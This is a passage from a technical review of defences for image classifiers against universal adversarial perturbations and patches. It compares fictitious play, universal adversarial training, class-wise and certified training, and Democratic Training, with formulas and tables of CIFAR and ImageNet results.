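| C₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| C₃ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C₄ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| **Average** | **0.617** | **0.217** | **0.117** | **0.050** |

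The general formula comes from adding up the columns. Write Hₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n for the n-th harmonic number. Clean images have weight 1 in C₀ and weight 1/i in every later Cᵢ, which adds up to 1 + Hₙ. Perturbation ξⱼ first appears in Cⱼ₊₁, so its column adds up to 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n, or Hₙ − Hⱼ. Dividing by the number of objectives gives

- weight of the clean images: (1 + Hₙ)/(n + 1)
- weight of ξⱼ: (Hₙ − Hⱼ)/(n + 1)

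The newest perturbation in the objective, ξₙ₋₁, has a weight of only 1/(n(n + 1)). In exact fictitious play, the classifier's next move would give it a weight of 1/n. The difference grows with every round. After 45 rounds, the weights compare as follows:

| | Exact best response | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2.2% | 11.7% |
| ξ₁ | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| ξ₂₂ | 2.2% | 1.5% |
| ξ₄₄ | 2.2% | 0.05% |

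The 22 newest perturbations together receive only about 15% of the weight. Each round has 10,000 training steps with 256 images per step, so the network trains on 2.56 million images in round 45, of which about 1,200 carry ξ₄₄. Even if the loss on those images were forty times as high as on the rest, they would contribute only about 2% of the objective.

After a perturbation enters, its weight rises until Hₙ − Hⱼ reaches 1, at about n = 2.7j, and then declines. For example, ξ₁₀ enters in round 11 with a weight of 0.8% and peaks at 3.4% around round 29. By the same rule, ξ₄₄ would peak around round 120.

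This seems an odd way to treat the newest perturbation, since the attacker has just designed it for a recent version of the network, whereas ξ₁ was designed for an undefended network. It is also the reverse of standard adversarial training, which uses only the newest perturbations. However, the heavy weight on clean images may help explain why the method lost little clean accuracy in the experiments.

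The weights alone would not prevent convergence. They give an equal-weight average of the attacker's mixtures after one round, after two rounds, and so on, where each mixture is itself an average. If those mixtures approach equilibrium strategies, so does their average, though somewhat later because the early rounds lose influence slowly.

This assumes that the implementation followed the published objective. A simpler program would draw uniformly from the stored perturbations, giving the newest the same weight as the oldest. Mummadi and colleagues did this when they later re-tested the method.

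### The algorithm

The algorithm repeats two operations:

1. Take K steps of stochastic gradient descent on the weighted objective, starting from the network's current parameters.
2. Find a universal perturbation for this network by gradient ascent, and add it to the store.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the current network. In round 1 the store contains only clean images, so that round is ordinary training. In round 2, clean images have a weight of 0.833 and ξ₁ has a weight of 0.167.

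The attacker in the second operation attacks only the current network, whereas the exact scheme averages the loss over all past classifiers. Pérolat and colleagues intend the current network to approximate the mixture of those classifiers, so that attacking it is nearly equivalent to attacking the mixture. If the approximation is poor, the attacker best-responds to the classifier's latest move while the classifier responds to the attacker's history. Robinson's convergence theorem does not cover this case because it requires both players to respond to histories.

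The order of play also changes. In the exact scheme, the attacker chooses ξₙ before seeing fₙ, but in the algorithm it attacks the network that has just finished its K steps. The attacker therefore always moves last, which makes the test at the end of each round harder.

Pérolat and colleagues mention one precedent for training a model on perturbations made for other models as well as the current one. Tramèr and colleagues did this in 2017, but with a separate perturbation for each input and for attackers who cannot look inside the network.

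### A random draw, an average or a single network

A defender can draw one of its past networks at random, average their predictions, or use the shortcut's single network f̃ₙ. These options have different guarantees.

Once the duality gap is small, fictitious play guarantees that a defender who draws one network at random for each image has a worst-case expected loss close to the value of the game. The defender must store every network but runs only one per image.

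Averaged predictions are at least as good in cross-entropy. The convexity argument that applied to f₁ and f₂ is a case of Jensen's inequality, which holds for any number N of stored networks. On every image and under every perturbation, the averaged prediction has a loss no higher than the expected loss of a random draw. With f̄ for the averaged classifier, it follows that

max over ξ of L(f̄, D_ξ) ≤ max over ξ of (1/N) · Σᵢ L(fᵢ, D_ξ)

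Any bound that fictitious play gives for the random draw therefore also applies to f̄. Even if the attacker redesigns its perturbation for f̄, it cannot push the loss above the right side.

The improvement can be large when the networks disagree. If one gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their losses are 0.105 and 2.303, with a mean of 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, and its loss is 0.693. If both gave 0.5, averaging would change nothing. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves the same inequality and shows that the size of the improvement depends on the correct label, as in this example, where the losses depend only on the probabilities for that label.

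Running every stored network on every image takes a lot of computation, but the defender can average a random subset instead. Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, proved that for convex losses, the expected loss never increases when another network joins the average. Their theorem requires the networks to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and drawing them at random ensures this. A defender who averages five randomly drawn networks per image should therefore expect a cross-entropy loss at least as low as with a single randomly drawn network.

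None of this holds for the number of errors. Mattei and Garreau averaged the predictions of many random variants of one network trained to tell melanomas from benign skin lesions. As they added variants, the cross-entropy fell steadily, but the overall accuracy followed no clear pattern. It rose on images where the average of very many variants was right, and fell on images where that average was wrong. An attack can create many images where the average is wrong. If a perturbation leaves 40% of the stored networks right about an image, a majority vote will always be wrong, while a network drawn at random will be right 40% of the time.

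A majority vote does have a guarantee, however. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) uses the fact that if fewer than half of the classifiers are wrong about an example, the majority is right. Suppose that, under some perturbation, a randomly drawn network has an error rate of 10%, averaged over images and networks. Then at most 20% of the images can be misclassified by half or more of the networks, so the majority vote has an error rate of at most 20%. In general, the error rate of the majority vote is at most twice that of a randomly drawn network.

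Averaged probabilities lack even this guarantee, because one confidently wrong network can outweigh several that are barely right. A defender who mainly cares about errors may therefore prefer voting to averaging, even though averaging gives lower cross-entropy.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to the single network

The single network minimises an average of objectives, which is different from averaging the networks that minimise each objective. In the game, it is a best response to a weighted history of the attacker's moves. Fictitious play's guarantee applies to the mixture of best responses from all rounds, not to any one of them.

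In the two-by-two example, the shortcut does worse than the equilibrium mixture. If f₁ and f₂ are the only classifiers available, the shortcut has to return one of them, whatever weights it uses, so its worst-case loss is 0.7 or 0.5, compared with 0.34 for the mixture.

An exact best response to any mixture of perturbations has a loss no higher than the value of the game, so the single network f̃ₙ has a weighted average loss of at most that value on the perturbations in its store. But this bound is loose for any single perturbation with a small weight. If the weighted average is 0.1 after 45 rounds, the loss on ξ₄₄ could still be as high as 207. There is no bound for perturbations outside the store.

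The prospects are better if the network is large enough to approximate averages of the smaller networks. A single network can then be an equilibrium classifier, at least approximately, and it is a best response to the attacker's equilibrium mixture. Other best responses may exist, but they must all give the correct label the same probability for every training image and every perturbation that the attacker uses at equilibrium. If two of them differed on one of these perturbed images, their average would have a lower loss than either, because the negative logarithm is strictly convex.

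If the weighted history approached that equilibrium mixture, the single network would therefore behave like an equilibrium classifier on those perturbations. It could still be vulnerable to perturbations that the attacker never uses at equilibrium, and nobody has shown that this algorithm's history approaches an equilibrium. The argument makes it plausible that the shortcut works better for large neural networks than for the two-by-two table, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

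| | Networks stored | Networks run per image | Worst-case cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | n + 1 | 1 | At most the value of the game plus the duality gap |
| Averaged predictions | n + 1 | n + 1 | At most that of the random draw |
| Single network | 1 | 1 | No guarantee |

Another way to save memory, which Pérolat and colleagues did not try, would be to train one network to imitate the averaged predictions directly. The average after round n is n parts the previous average and one part fₙ, so the defender would need only the previous imitation and the newest classifier. Errors in the imitation could build up over the rounds, but the network would at least be trained to approximate the classifier to which Jensen's inequality applies.

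### The experiments

Pérolat and colleagues ran five experiments, three with universal perturbations and two with universal patches:

| Data and attack | Network | Limit on the attack | Training steps per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, perturbation | 12 layers | budget of 16 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, perturbation | 12 layers | budget of 8 | 10,000 |
| ImageNet, perturbation | ResNet-50 | budget of 24 | 5,000 |
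| CIFAR-100, patch | 12 layers | diameter 0.4 of the image | 5,000 |
| ImageNet, patch | ResNet-50 | diameter 0.5 of the image | 5,000 |

The step counts come from their list of settings. For the first two experiments, the list conflicts with their main text, which gives 5,000 steps for all experiments. On CIFAR-10, the learning rate falls by a factor of ten after 150,000, 300,000 and 450,000 steps. At 10,000 steps per round, the last drop comes after 45 rounds. Mummadi and colleagues judged from the published curves that training had levelled off by then.

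The budgets are large compared with the 8 that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 and the 10 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used on ImageNet.

The method takes roughly 1.8 times as much computation as ordinary training. On CIFAR, a round requires 2.56 million image gradients to train the network and another 2 million to find the perturbation. On ImageNet, the figures are 1.28 million and 1 million. Adversarial training with seven attack steps takes several times more computation, because it needs seven additional gradients for every image it alters.

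At the end of each round, Pérolat and colleagues measured the network's accuracy on clean images and on images with the newest universal perturbation, using separate samples from the training, validation and test sets. The network had not yet trained on the newest perturbation, so high accuracy against it could not come from memorising the perturbations already stored.

The 2018 paper presents its results as curves over the rounds and discusses them without giving numerical accuracies. On CIFAR-10, it compares fictitious play with ordinary training and with standard adversarial training, which weights clean and altered images equally. Ordinary training had the highest clean accuracy, followed closely by fictitious play and then by adversarial training. Only fictitious play was robust to universal perturbations. The researchers reported, with some surprise, that adversarial training provided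 no robustness at all.

On CIFAR-100, where the budget was half as large, the method's universal accuracy nearly matched its clean accuracy, while ordinary training had low universal accuracy. The researchers conclude that making a classifier robust reduces its clean accuracy, and that the loss grows with the set of perturbations a defence has to resist. This would explain why adversarial training, which has to deal with a separate perturbation for every image, lost more clean accuracy.

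The results for patches were similar. On CIFAR-100, the method had slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training but higher accuracy under attack. On ImageNet, it also made the network considerably more robust. Pérolat and colleagues described it as the first defence against universal patches.

### One attack as the only test

Each round's test uses a new perturbation, but one generated with the same attack, budget and settings as the training perturbations. The test therefore cannot show whether the network has learned to resist only that attack.

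*Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* tested a network that had trained against a single patch, which was updated during training. The network's accuracy was 49% on clean images and 41% when the attacker started its search from random pixels, but only 9% when the attacker started from a piece of a real photograph. A test with only the first attack would have made the defence look quite successful. A network that trains on dozens of stored perturbations may not fail in this way, but the paper warns that it could still overfit if the set grows slowly, because the network takes thousands of steps before the set changes.

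The 2018 attack may also have been too weak to use its full budget. The listed step size for the CIFAR attacks is 2 × 10⁻⁵, which only makes sense if pixel values run from 0 to 1. In 20,000 steps, a pixel value can then change by at most 0.4, or 102 on the 0–255 scale, and only if the gradients of all images agree in sign at every step. To get from 0 to the CIFAR-10 budget of 16, the average sign must be at least 0.16, so about 58% of the images must favour the same direction throughout. Where the majority is smaller, the attack leaves part of the budget unused. The sign rule that Shafahi and colleagues use avoids this problem because it takes a full step however small the majority is.

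Another gap in the patch experiments is that Pérolat and colleagues compared their method only with ordinary training. The patches hide part of each image, so the network could have improved by learning to recognise partly hidden objects. Training with patches of random noise would have tested this. *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* describes training with noise patches as helpful against occlusion but unlikely to help against universal patch attacks, which suggests that learning to handle occlusion is probably not the main explanation.

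### Whether remembering old perturbations helped

The method's main idea is that a classifier should train on past perturbations as well as the latest one. Pérolat and colleagues did not compare the method with an otherwise identical version that trains only on clean images and the newest universal perturbation. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of training on past perturbations from that of training on universal perturbations in general. Running this version would take no more computation than the original, because the attacker would still compute one perturbation per round.

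They considered another baseline, adversarial training with a new universal perturbation for every batch, but reasonably rejected it as infeasible. Computing a universal perturbation on CIFAR took 2 million image gradients, while computing seven-step perturbations for a batch of 256 images takes about 1,800, so this baseline's attack would have needed roughly 1,100 times as many gradients per batch. Shafahi and colleagues soon avoided this problem by keeping one perturbation throughout training and updating it slightly with each batch.

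The published curves also don't show how the final network performs against old perturbations. Memory should matter most there, because Hamm and Mehra had found that a network retrained on new attacks can lose its resistance to earlier ones. Pérolat and colleagues still had every perturbation in their store, so they could have measured the final network's accuracy under each one with very little work.

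### The adversarial training baseline

The claim that the method beats adversarial training rests mainly on results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 16. Adversarial training fails there, which is puzzling because robustness to per-input perturbations implies robustness to universal ones at the same budget. Pérolat and colleagues attribute the failure to the unusually large perturbations.

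This could have happened in two ways. If the network trained with a smaller budget, such as the usual 8, it was tested on perturbations twice as large as those it had trained on, and the comparison was unfair. If it trained with a budget of 16, adversarial training must have failed against per-input perturbations too. The description does not give a separate budget for the baseline, which suggests it was 16. In that case, the result shows that per-input training can fail at budgets where training on universal perturbations still works, which would be a real advantage of the method.

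Adversarial training is a much stronger baseline at a budget of 8. Shafahi and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with universal perturbations of that size, and it classified 86.1% of images correctly, compared with 87.3% without an attack. Pérolat and colleagues used the same budget in their CIFAR-100 experiment, but in discussing it they compare their method only with ordinary training. When Mummadi and colleagues later ran their own version of the method on CIFAR-10, it did worse than standard adversarial training.

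## Robust optimisation and adversarial training against universal attacks

Pérolat and colleagues did not test adversarial training on universal perturbations because computing a new one for every batch would have taken far too long. By the end of 2018, two other groups had found faster methods. Shafahi and colleagues kept a single perturbation and improved it slightly with every batch. Mummadi and colleagues computed new perturbations that only had to work on a small group of images. Both methods are forms of robust optimisation, in which the classifier trains against an approximately worst perturbation for its current parameters, without storing earlier ones.

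### One perturbation carried through training

Universal adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, has the same min-max goal as the 2018 game. On CIFAR-10 it repeats two operations for every batch of 128 images:

1. Add the current perturbation δ to all images in the batch, and take one gradient step that lowers the loss by changing the network's parameters.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ on the same batch, and take one step that raises the loss: δ ← Π(δ + ε · sign(average gradient)).

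The next batch starts with this δ. The attack therefore needs only one extra gradient per image, or 128 per batch, whereas computing a universal perturbation from scratch with the 2018 method would need two million. Training takes about twice as long as usual. Standard adversarial training with seven attack steps needs eight gradients per image, compared with two for this method, so it takes about four times as much computation.

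The step size equals the whole budget, ε, so if δ starts at zero, each of its values is always −ε, 0 or ε. Two consecutive updates in the same direction can move a value from one end of the range to the other. The perturbation can therefore adapt quickly, but it mostly reflects the last few batches. Mummadi and colleagues doubted that a perturbation updated this way could keep up with the changing network.

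Shafahi and colleagues checked how much each update strengthened the attack by measuring the network's accuracy just before and just after it. The drop was largest with the sign rule. With plain gradient ascent it was too small to see on a plot, and networks trained that way were relatively vulnerable. The results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy |
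|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Per-input, one attack step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Per-input, seven attack steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Universal, Adam | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| Universal, sign rule | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal, low-cost version | 93.5% | 86.1% |

The version in the last row computes both gradients in a single backward pass and then updates the parameters and δ together. Ordinary training already needs this pass for the parameters, so the attack adds almost no computation. However, the update to δ no longer takes the new parameters into account. The error rate under attack rises from 8.2% to 13.9%, although Shafahi and colleagues call the loss of robustness slight.

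The method also works on ImageNet, where they used a budget of 10. The results for AlexNet, an older and fairly small network, were:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Universal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| Universal, low-cost version | 48.4% | 28.3% |

AlexNet lost 6.9 percentage points of clean accuracy, compared with 1.7 for the CIFAR-10 network trained with the same update rule. On the larger ResNet-101, universal adversarial training raised accuracy under universal perturbations from 7.2% to 74.4%.

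These results bear on whether training needs to store old perturbations. Universal adversarial training uses only the latest one, and procedures of this kind can cycle. But when Shafahi and colleagues tested the finished CIFAR-10 network with a newly computed attack, it still classified 91.8% of images correctly. If that attack was close to the worst perturbation within the budget, no perturbation from earlier in training can lower accuracy much further, because the earlier ones lie within the same budget. The network therefore seems to have stayed robust to earlier perturbations even though training did not store them.

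One possible reason is that neither player gets far ahead of the other. Balcan and colleagues found that alternating training did much less harm when the classifier took only one gradient step per round, as it does in this method. The network is also trained on many versions of δ over 80,000 steps, while the 2018 algorithm produced about 45 perturbations in 450,000 steps.

Shafahi and colleagues did not run fictitious play. They dismissed it as slow, saying that it generates a universal perturbation after every gradient step on the network, but the 2018 algorithm does so only once every 5,000 or 10,000 steps. They also used perturbation budgets at most half as large as those of Pérolat and colleagues on the same datasets, so their results do not show which method is better against larger perturbations.

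The protection is also specific to universal attacks. When Shafahi and colleagues attacked each image separately with 20 gradient steps, the CIFAR-10 network trained with the sign rule classified 17.2% of images correctly, and the one trained with Adam only 2.6%.

### Perturbations shared by a group of images

Mummadi and colleagues modify standard adversarial training by dividing each batch of 128 images into groups of s that share a perturbation. In every attack step, they update a group's perturbation using the loss averaged over its images. Setting s = 1 gives standard adversarial training, while s = 128 gives one perturbation for the whole batch. The amount of computation is about the same for any s, because each attack step needs one gradient per image.

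The universal risk is at most the adversarial risk, and the risks for groups lie between them. Let R(s) be the average loss when the attacker picks the worst perturbation for each group of s images. Then

adversarial risk = R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(128) ≥ universal risk

This holds because any perturbation the attacker chooses for a group of 2s images could also be used for each of the two groups of s images that form it. Choosing separately for each smaller group can therefore do at least as much damage. The last inequality holds for the same reason, since a universal attacker has to make one choice for all batches. In practice, the ordering also requires the attack to come close to the worst perturbation for each group.

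A rough calculation shows how quickly the bound tightens as groups grow. Suppose the perturbation is so small that the loss changes linearly. The attacker can then raise a group's average loss by ε times the ℓ1 norm of the group's average gradient. Split each image's gradient into a part common to all images and a part specific to that image, and suppose the specific parts are independent and have mean zero. Averaging over s images leaves the common part unchanged and shrinks the specific part by a factor of about √s. At s = 64, the specific part is down to an eighth of its original size, so the average gradient is mostly the common part, which a universal attacker can also exploit. Doubling the group to 128 would reduce the specific part only from 12.5% to 8.8% of its original size. This fits with the preliminary experiments of Mummadi and colleagues, in which groups larger than 64 brought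 little further benefit.

With a tighter bound, the network has to resist fewer attacks that a universal attacker could never carry out, so it can train with larger budgets and lose less clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a training budget of 14 and a weight of 0.7 on the altered images, clean accuracy was 78.8% for s = 1, 85.7% for s = 8 and 89.9% for s = 64.

Mummadi and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the image can weaken existing features, such as the edge of a windowsill, as well as add misleading patterns. A universal attacker doesn't know which images the perturbation will be applied to, so it can only add patterns. On their account, a network trained on perturbations shared across many images therefore mostly learns to resist added patterns.

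### How much clean accuracy the defence costs

Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness by the smallest budget at which a universal perturbation makes the network misclassify 75% of images, rather than by accuracy at a fixed budget. A higher number means a more robust network. Their undefended CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 93.3% and reached a 75% error rate at a budget of 14.9.

They then continued the training of this network for 65 passes through the data, with nine training budgets from 2 to 26 and four different weights on the altered images. This produced 36 networks for each group size. The next table gives the most robust network among those with at least a certain clean accuracy:

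| Clean accuracy of at least | s = 1 (standard) | s = 8 | s = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | none | 23.4 | 23.9 |
| 92% | 28.1 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 90% | 33.6 | 36.6 | 39.1 |
| 88% | 42.1 | 44.1 | 44.1 |
| 85% | 46.1 | 45.1 | 51.1 |

Groups of 64 perform best or tie for best at every level. Mummadi and colleagues report that these groups have an advantage of about 5 over standard training, and in the table it ranges from 1.5 to 5.5. One network with a clean accuracy of 89.9% reached a robustness of 44.1, nearly three times that of the undefended network.

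The measurements are noisy, however, because they use only 512 test images and the search for a perturbation can miss the worst one. For standard adversarial training with equal weights on clean and altered images, robustness was 55.8, 93.3 and 63.8 at training budgets of 18, 22 and 26. The jump to 93.3 is probably an artefact of the attack. Differences of one or two points in the table therefore mean little, though the overall pattern favours larger groups.

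On photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, the undefended network had a clean accuracy of 77.6% and a robustness of 8.4. Training with groups of 32 produced one network with a robustness of 14.9 at almost the same clean accuracy, and another with a robustness of 25.6 at 72.7%. At a clean accuracy of about 75%, standard training and groups of 32 gave similar robustness. Standard training reached 20.2 at 74.8%, and groups of 32 reached 19.7 at 75.2%.

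The difference was much larger in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. In the targeted attacks, the attacker wanted the network to output a particular false scene, and an attack counted as successful when 95% of the pixels matched it. The table shows the smallest budget that Mummadi and colleagues found for a successful attack:

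| Attack | Undefended | Standard adversarial training | Shared, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal, targeted | 19.9 | 62.5 | 111.7 |
| Universal, untargeted | 8.5 | 25 | 47.8 |
| Per-input, targeted | about 3 | 11 | 5.9 |

The two defended networks performed about equally well on clean images. Standard training reached that level with a training budget of 8 and shared training with a budget of 30, which probably accounts for much of the difference. But the network trained on shared perturbations was only about half as robust to per-input attacks as the one given standard training (last row).

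### The direct comparison with fictitious play

Mummadi and colleagues also tested two earlier defences on CIFAR-10: the retraining procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and fictitious play. For any network these defences produced, every variant of adversarial training, including the standard one, produced a network with a better combination of clean accuracy and robustness to a gradient-based universal attack. One pass through the training data took 189 seconds with standard or shared adversarial training, 3,118 seconds with the retraining procedure and 3,840 seconds with fictitious play.

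This looks like a clear defeat for the 2018 method, but the version in the test differed from the published one in several ways:

| | Published algorithm | Version in the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 12 layers | ResNet-20 with widened layers |
| Attack used in training | Gradient ascent, 20,000 steps | DeepFool-based, on the whole training set |
| Network training per new perturbation | 10,000 steps, about 51 epochs | 1 epoch |
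| Length of training | 45 rounds, about 2,300 epochs | 45 epochs |
| Weight of perturbed images | 88% after 45 rounds | 25% |
| Weight of each stored perturbation | Highest for the oldest | Equal |

The length of training may be the most important difference. Mummadi and colleagues chose 45 epochs because the 2018 curves had levelled off by then. But those curves are plotted against rounds of the outer loop, and with 50,000 training images, each round is about 51 epochs. If the re-test used epochs in the usual sense, the network received about 2% as much training as in the original experiment. Starting from an already trained network would make up for some of this, but the classifier would still have had only one epoch to respond to each new perturbation.

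The re-test's loss also did less to encourage robustness, because three quarters of it came from clean images. Under the published objective, clean images would have contributed less than an eighth after 45 rounds. However, weighting the stored perturbations equally may have helped, because the published scheme gives the newest ones almost no weight.

The times per epoch are also misleading. Adversarial training with four attack steps needs five gradients per image, so computing one gradient for every image took roughly 38 seconds. The published algorithm needs about 1.8 times as many gradients as ordinary training, so it would have taken about 67 seconds per epoch, less than adversarial training. The 3,840 seconds come from running the slow DeepFool-based attack on the whole training set before every epoch.

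At 67 seconds per epoch, the original 2,300-epoch schedule for fictitious play would take about 43 hours on the same hardware. The 65 epochs of shared adversarial training took less than three and a half hours, not counting the initial training of the network. Adversarial training is therefore much faster overall, unless fictitious play also works with a much shorter schedule.

The ranking also depended on the attack. A second test used DeepFool-based perturbations with a budget of 20. Training with groups of 64 again dominated fictitious play, but Mummadi and colleagues do not claim that it dominated standard adversarial training. The second test suited fictitious play, which had trained on exactly this kind of perturbation, while the first suited adversarial training, which had trained against gradient-based attacks.

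Tuning was also uneven, with one setting for fictitious play and 36 for each form of adversarial training. Comparing the best of many networks with a single one favours adversarial training. Mummadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not replicate the original setup exactly, but point out that their version reached a similar balance of accuracy and robustness to that in the 2018 curves. This is only limited reassurance that their version was not badly broken, because the two results come from different networks, attacks and budgets.

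The best supported result is that shared adversarial training performs better, since this held under both attacks. It is unknown how large its advantage over the published algorithm would be, or whether standard adversarial training would also outperform that algorithm.

### Two opposite results for standard adversarial training

The two groups also disagree about standard adversarial training. In their 2018 experiment on CIFAR-10, Pérolat and colleagues found that it gave no robustness to universal perturbations, which they blamed on their unusually large budget of 16. Mummadi and colleagues called it "surprisingly effective", and at a budget of 8 the evidence certainly supports them. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, trained their own networks and obtained a universal accuracy of 86.1% with a wide network, the same as Shafahi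 and colleagues, and 82.6% with a smaller one.

However, the budget alone does not seem to explain the conflict. Mummadi and colleagues trained one network with the same equal weights as in the 2018 baseline and a training budget of 8. Their attack needed a budget of 42.3 to make this network misclassify 75% of images, so at 16 it must have misclassified fewer than 75%. They also trained networks at budgets of 14 and 18, on either side of the one used in 2018. These reached 75% errors only at 61.3 and 55.8, so standard adversarial training can provide robustness at such budgets, although clean accuracy fell sharply, to 71.8% and 66.6%.

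A weak attack in the 2018 tests cannot be the reason either, because it would have made the adversarially trained network look more robust than it was.

The training of the baseline may also have differed. Mummadi and colleagues started from a network that already worked well on clean images and used a low learning rate. They also scaled the attack with the budget, taking four steps of half the budget each, so a pixel value could move across the whole permitted range. Pérolat and colleagues say only that they followed the procedure of Mądry and colleagues. If they kept its seven steps of size 2, a pixel value could move by at most 14 from its random starting point, while the permitted range at a budget of 16 is 32 wide. The training attack would then often have stopped well short of the worst perturbation.

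This would weaken the baseline but would probably not eliminate its robustness. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that the 2018 network failed to train properly against such large perturbations. In any case, the result is weak evidence about adversarial training in general and weak support for the claim that fictitious play is superior.

### A separate perturbation for each class

Benz and colleagues noticed that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a single perturbation lowered accuracy for every class except "bird". When they computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to about 10% or less for all ten classes.

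They therefore changed universal adversarial training to carry one perturbation per class. Each training image receives the perturbation that belongs to its correct label, and each perturbation is updated only on images of its class. A real attacker could not do this, because it would have to know the class of every image in advance. For training, it has a similar effect to sharing perturbations within groups: the attacker is stronger than a universal one and weaker than one that treats every image separately. The results at a budget of 8, with a wide network, were:

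| Training method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 universal | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 20.2% | 81.9% | 5.4% |
| Per-input, seven attack steps | 86.8% | 86.1% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| Universal | 94.4% | 89.8% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| Universal, one per class | 94.9% | 94.8% | 77.1% | 74.0% |

The class-wise method cuts the error rate under attack on CIFAR-10 from 10.2% to 5.2% and raises universal accuracy on ten ImageNet classes from 81.3% to 90.4%. Since Shafahi and colleagues had not published their code, Benz and colleagues wrote their own version of universal adversarial training, and its universal accuracy was two points below the original figure.

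An accuracy loss of only 0.1 points under attack is remarkable and should be tested with more than one kind of attack. All these tests used the same gradient attack, run for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The training method could also have a weakness, because the added pattern depends on the correct label. The network could therefore lower its training loss by recognising the pattern and ignoring the image. The high clean accuracy shows that the network did not rely on this, but recognising the pattern may have helped it cope with the training perturbations in ways that do not carry over to other attacks.

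Du, Zheng and colleagues (2022) argue in *Defending Against Universal Attack via Curvature-Aware Category Adversarial Training* that an ordinary universal perturbation contains much that relates to other categories, so adding it to a picture of a dog changes the picture more than necessary. In their analysis, training on such perturbations causes more errors where the decision boundary curves strongly around the images. They instead build one mask per category by accumulating gradient directions over many steps, and add each mask only to images of its category.

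To speed up training, they also use one process to train the network while a second prepares the masks for the next epoch. The classifier therefore always trains on masks made for a slightly older version of itself. Fictitious play deliberately involves a much longer delay, so a delay of one epoch may do little harm.

### Training for a guarantee

Every universal accuracy above is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, instead train networks whose robustness a computer can prove.

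The proof technique passes a range of values for each pixel through the network, layer by layer, and calculates the range of possible scores for each class. If the correct class has the highest score throughout these ranges, no perturbation within the budget can cause an error. The calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, so the method often fails to prove robustness that exists. Networks can be trained to keep the ranges narrow, but this usually reduces clean accuracy substantially.

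Xu and Singh note that a universal perturbation is harmful only if it fools the network on several images, and they use this to reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Their method, CITRUS, computes a perturbation for each image in a batch, adds it to all the other images, and trains the network to be provably correct in a small region around each result. When they also added each perturbation to the image it was computed from, clean accuracy fell from 63.1% to 50.2%, while provable accuracy hardly changed.

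For CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8 they report:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Provable accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Per-input, seven attack steps | 87.3% | 0.0% |
| Universal | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| Universal, one per class | 94.9% | 1.5% |
| SABR, an earlier certified method | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

The provable accuracy is a lower bound on the share of images that the network classifies correctly when the attacker chooses the worst perturbation for five images at a time. This attacker is stronger than a universal one, so the bound also holds for universal attacks. For universal adversarial training, the bound is 0.9% and the accuracy under the strongest attack in the experiments was about 92%, so the true universal accuracy could lie anywhere between the two. The low bound does not imply that anyone knows a perturbation that breaks universal adversarial training.

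A defender who needs a guarantee loses about 30 points of clean accuracy. The trade-off is better with a budget of 2, where CITRUS had a clean accuracy of 83.5% and a provable accuracy of 67.0%.

### Democratic Training

Adversarial training usually requires a lot of data and control over the whole training process. In *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) consider a defender who has received a trained network and has at most 5% of the training images.

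They looked at how the activity in a layer is spread over its neurons. To measure this, they turn the neurons' activations into probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to one and calculate the entropy

H = −Σ pₖ · log pₖ

The entropy is high when many neurons contribute about equally and low when a few dominate. Universal perturbations lowered it, most strongly in the deeper layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the perturbation introduces a few features that dominate the rest of the image, which gives the method its name.

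The defence perturbs clean images in small steps, within a budget, to lower the entropy in a late layer. It then trains the network to classify both the clean and the perturbed images correctly. This is still adversarial training with a separate perturbation for each image, but the attacker in the training loop minimises entropy without using the correct label or the loss. The two players now have different objectives, so the game is no longer zero-sum.

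Sun and colleagues tested seven networks on five datasets, using universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen false label. On average, the repair took 19 minutes and cut the share of images that received this label from 79.4% to 2.8%. It raised average universal accuracy from 12.6% to 69.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Universal accuracy reached 86.0% for a wide CIFAR-10 network, but only 43.1% for VGG-19 on ImageNet. The defence also worked against four other ways of producing the attack, including a patch that covers 2% of the image, with average universal accuracies between 66% and 73%.

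They compared the method with several alternatives on six of the networks:

| Defence | Universal accuracy | Images given the attacker's label | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 29.5% | 45.5% | −16.8 points |
| The same, with the attacker's label known | 46.4% | 16.7% | −10.4 points |
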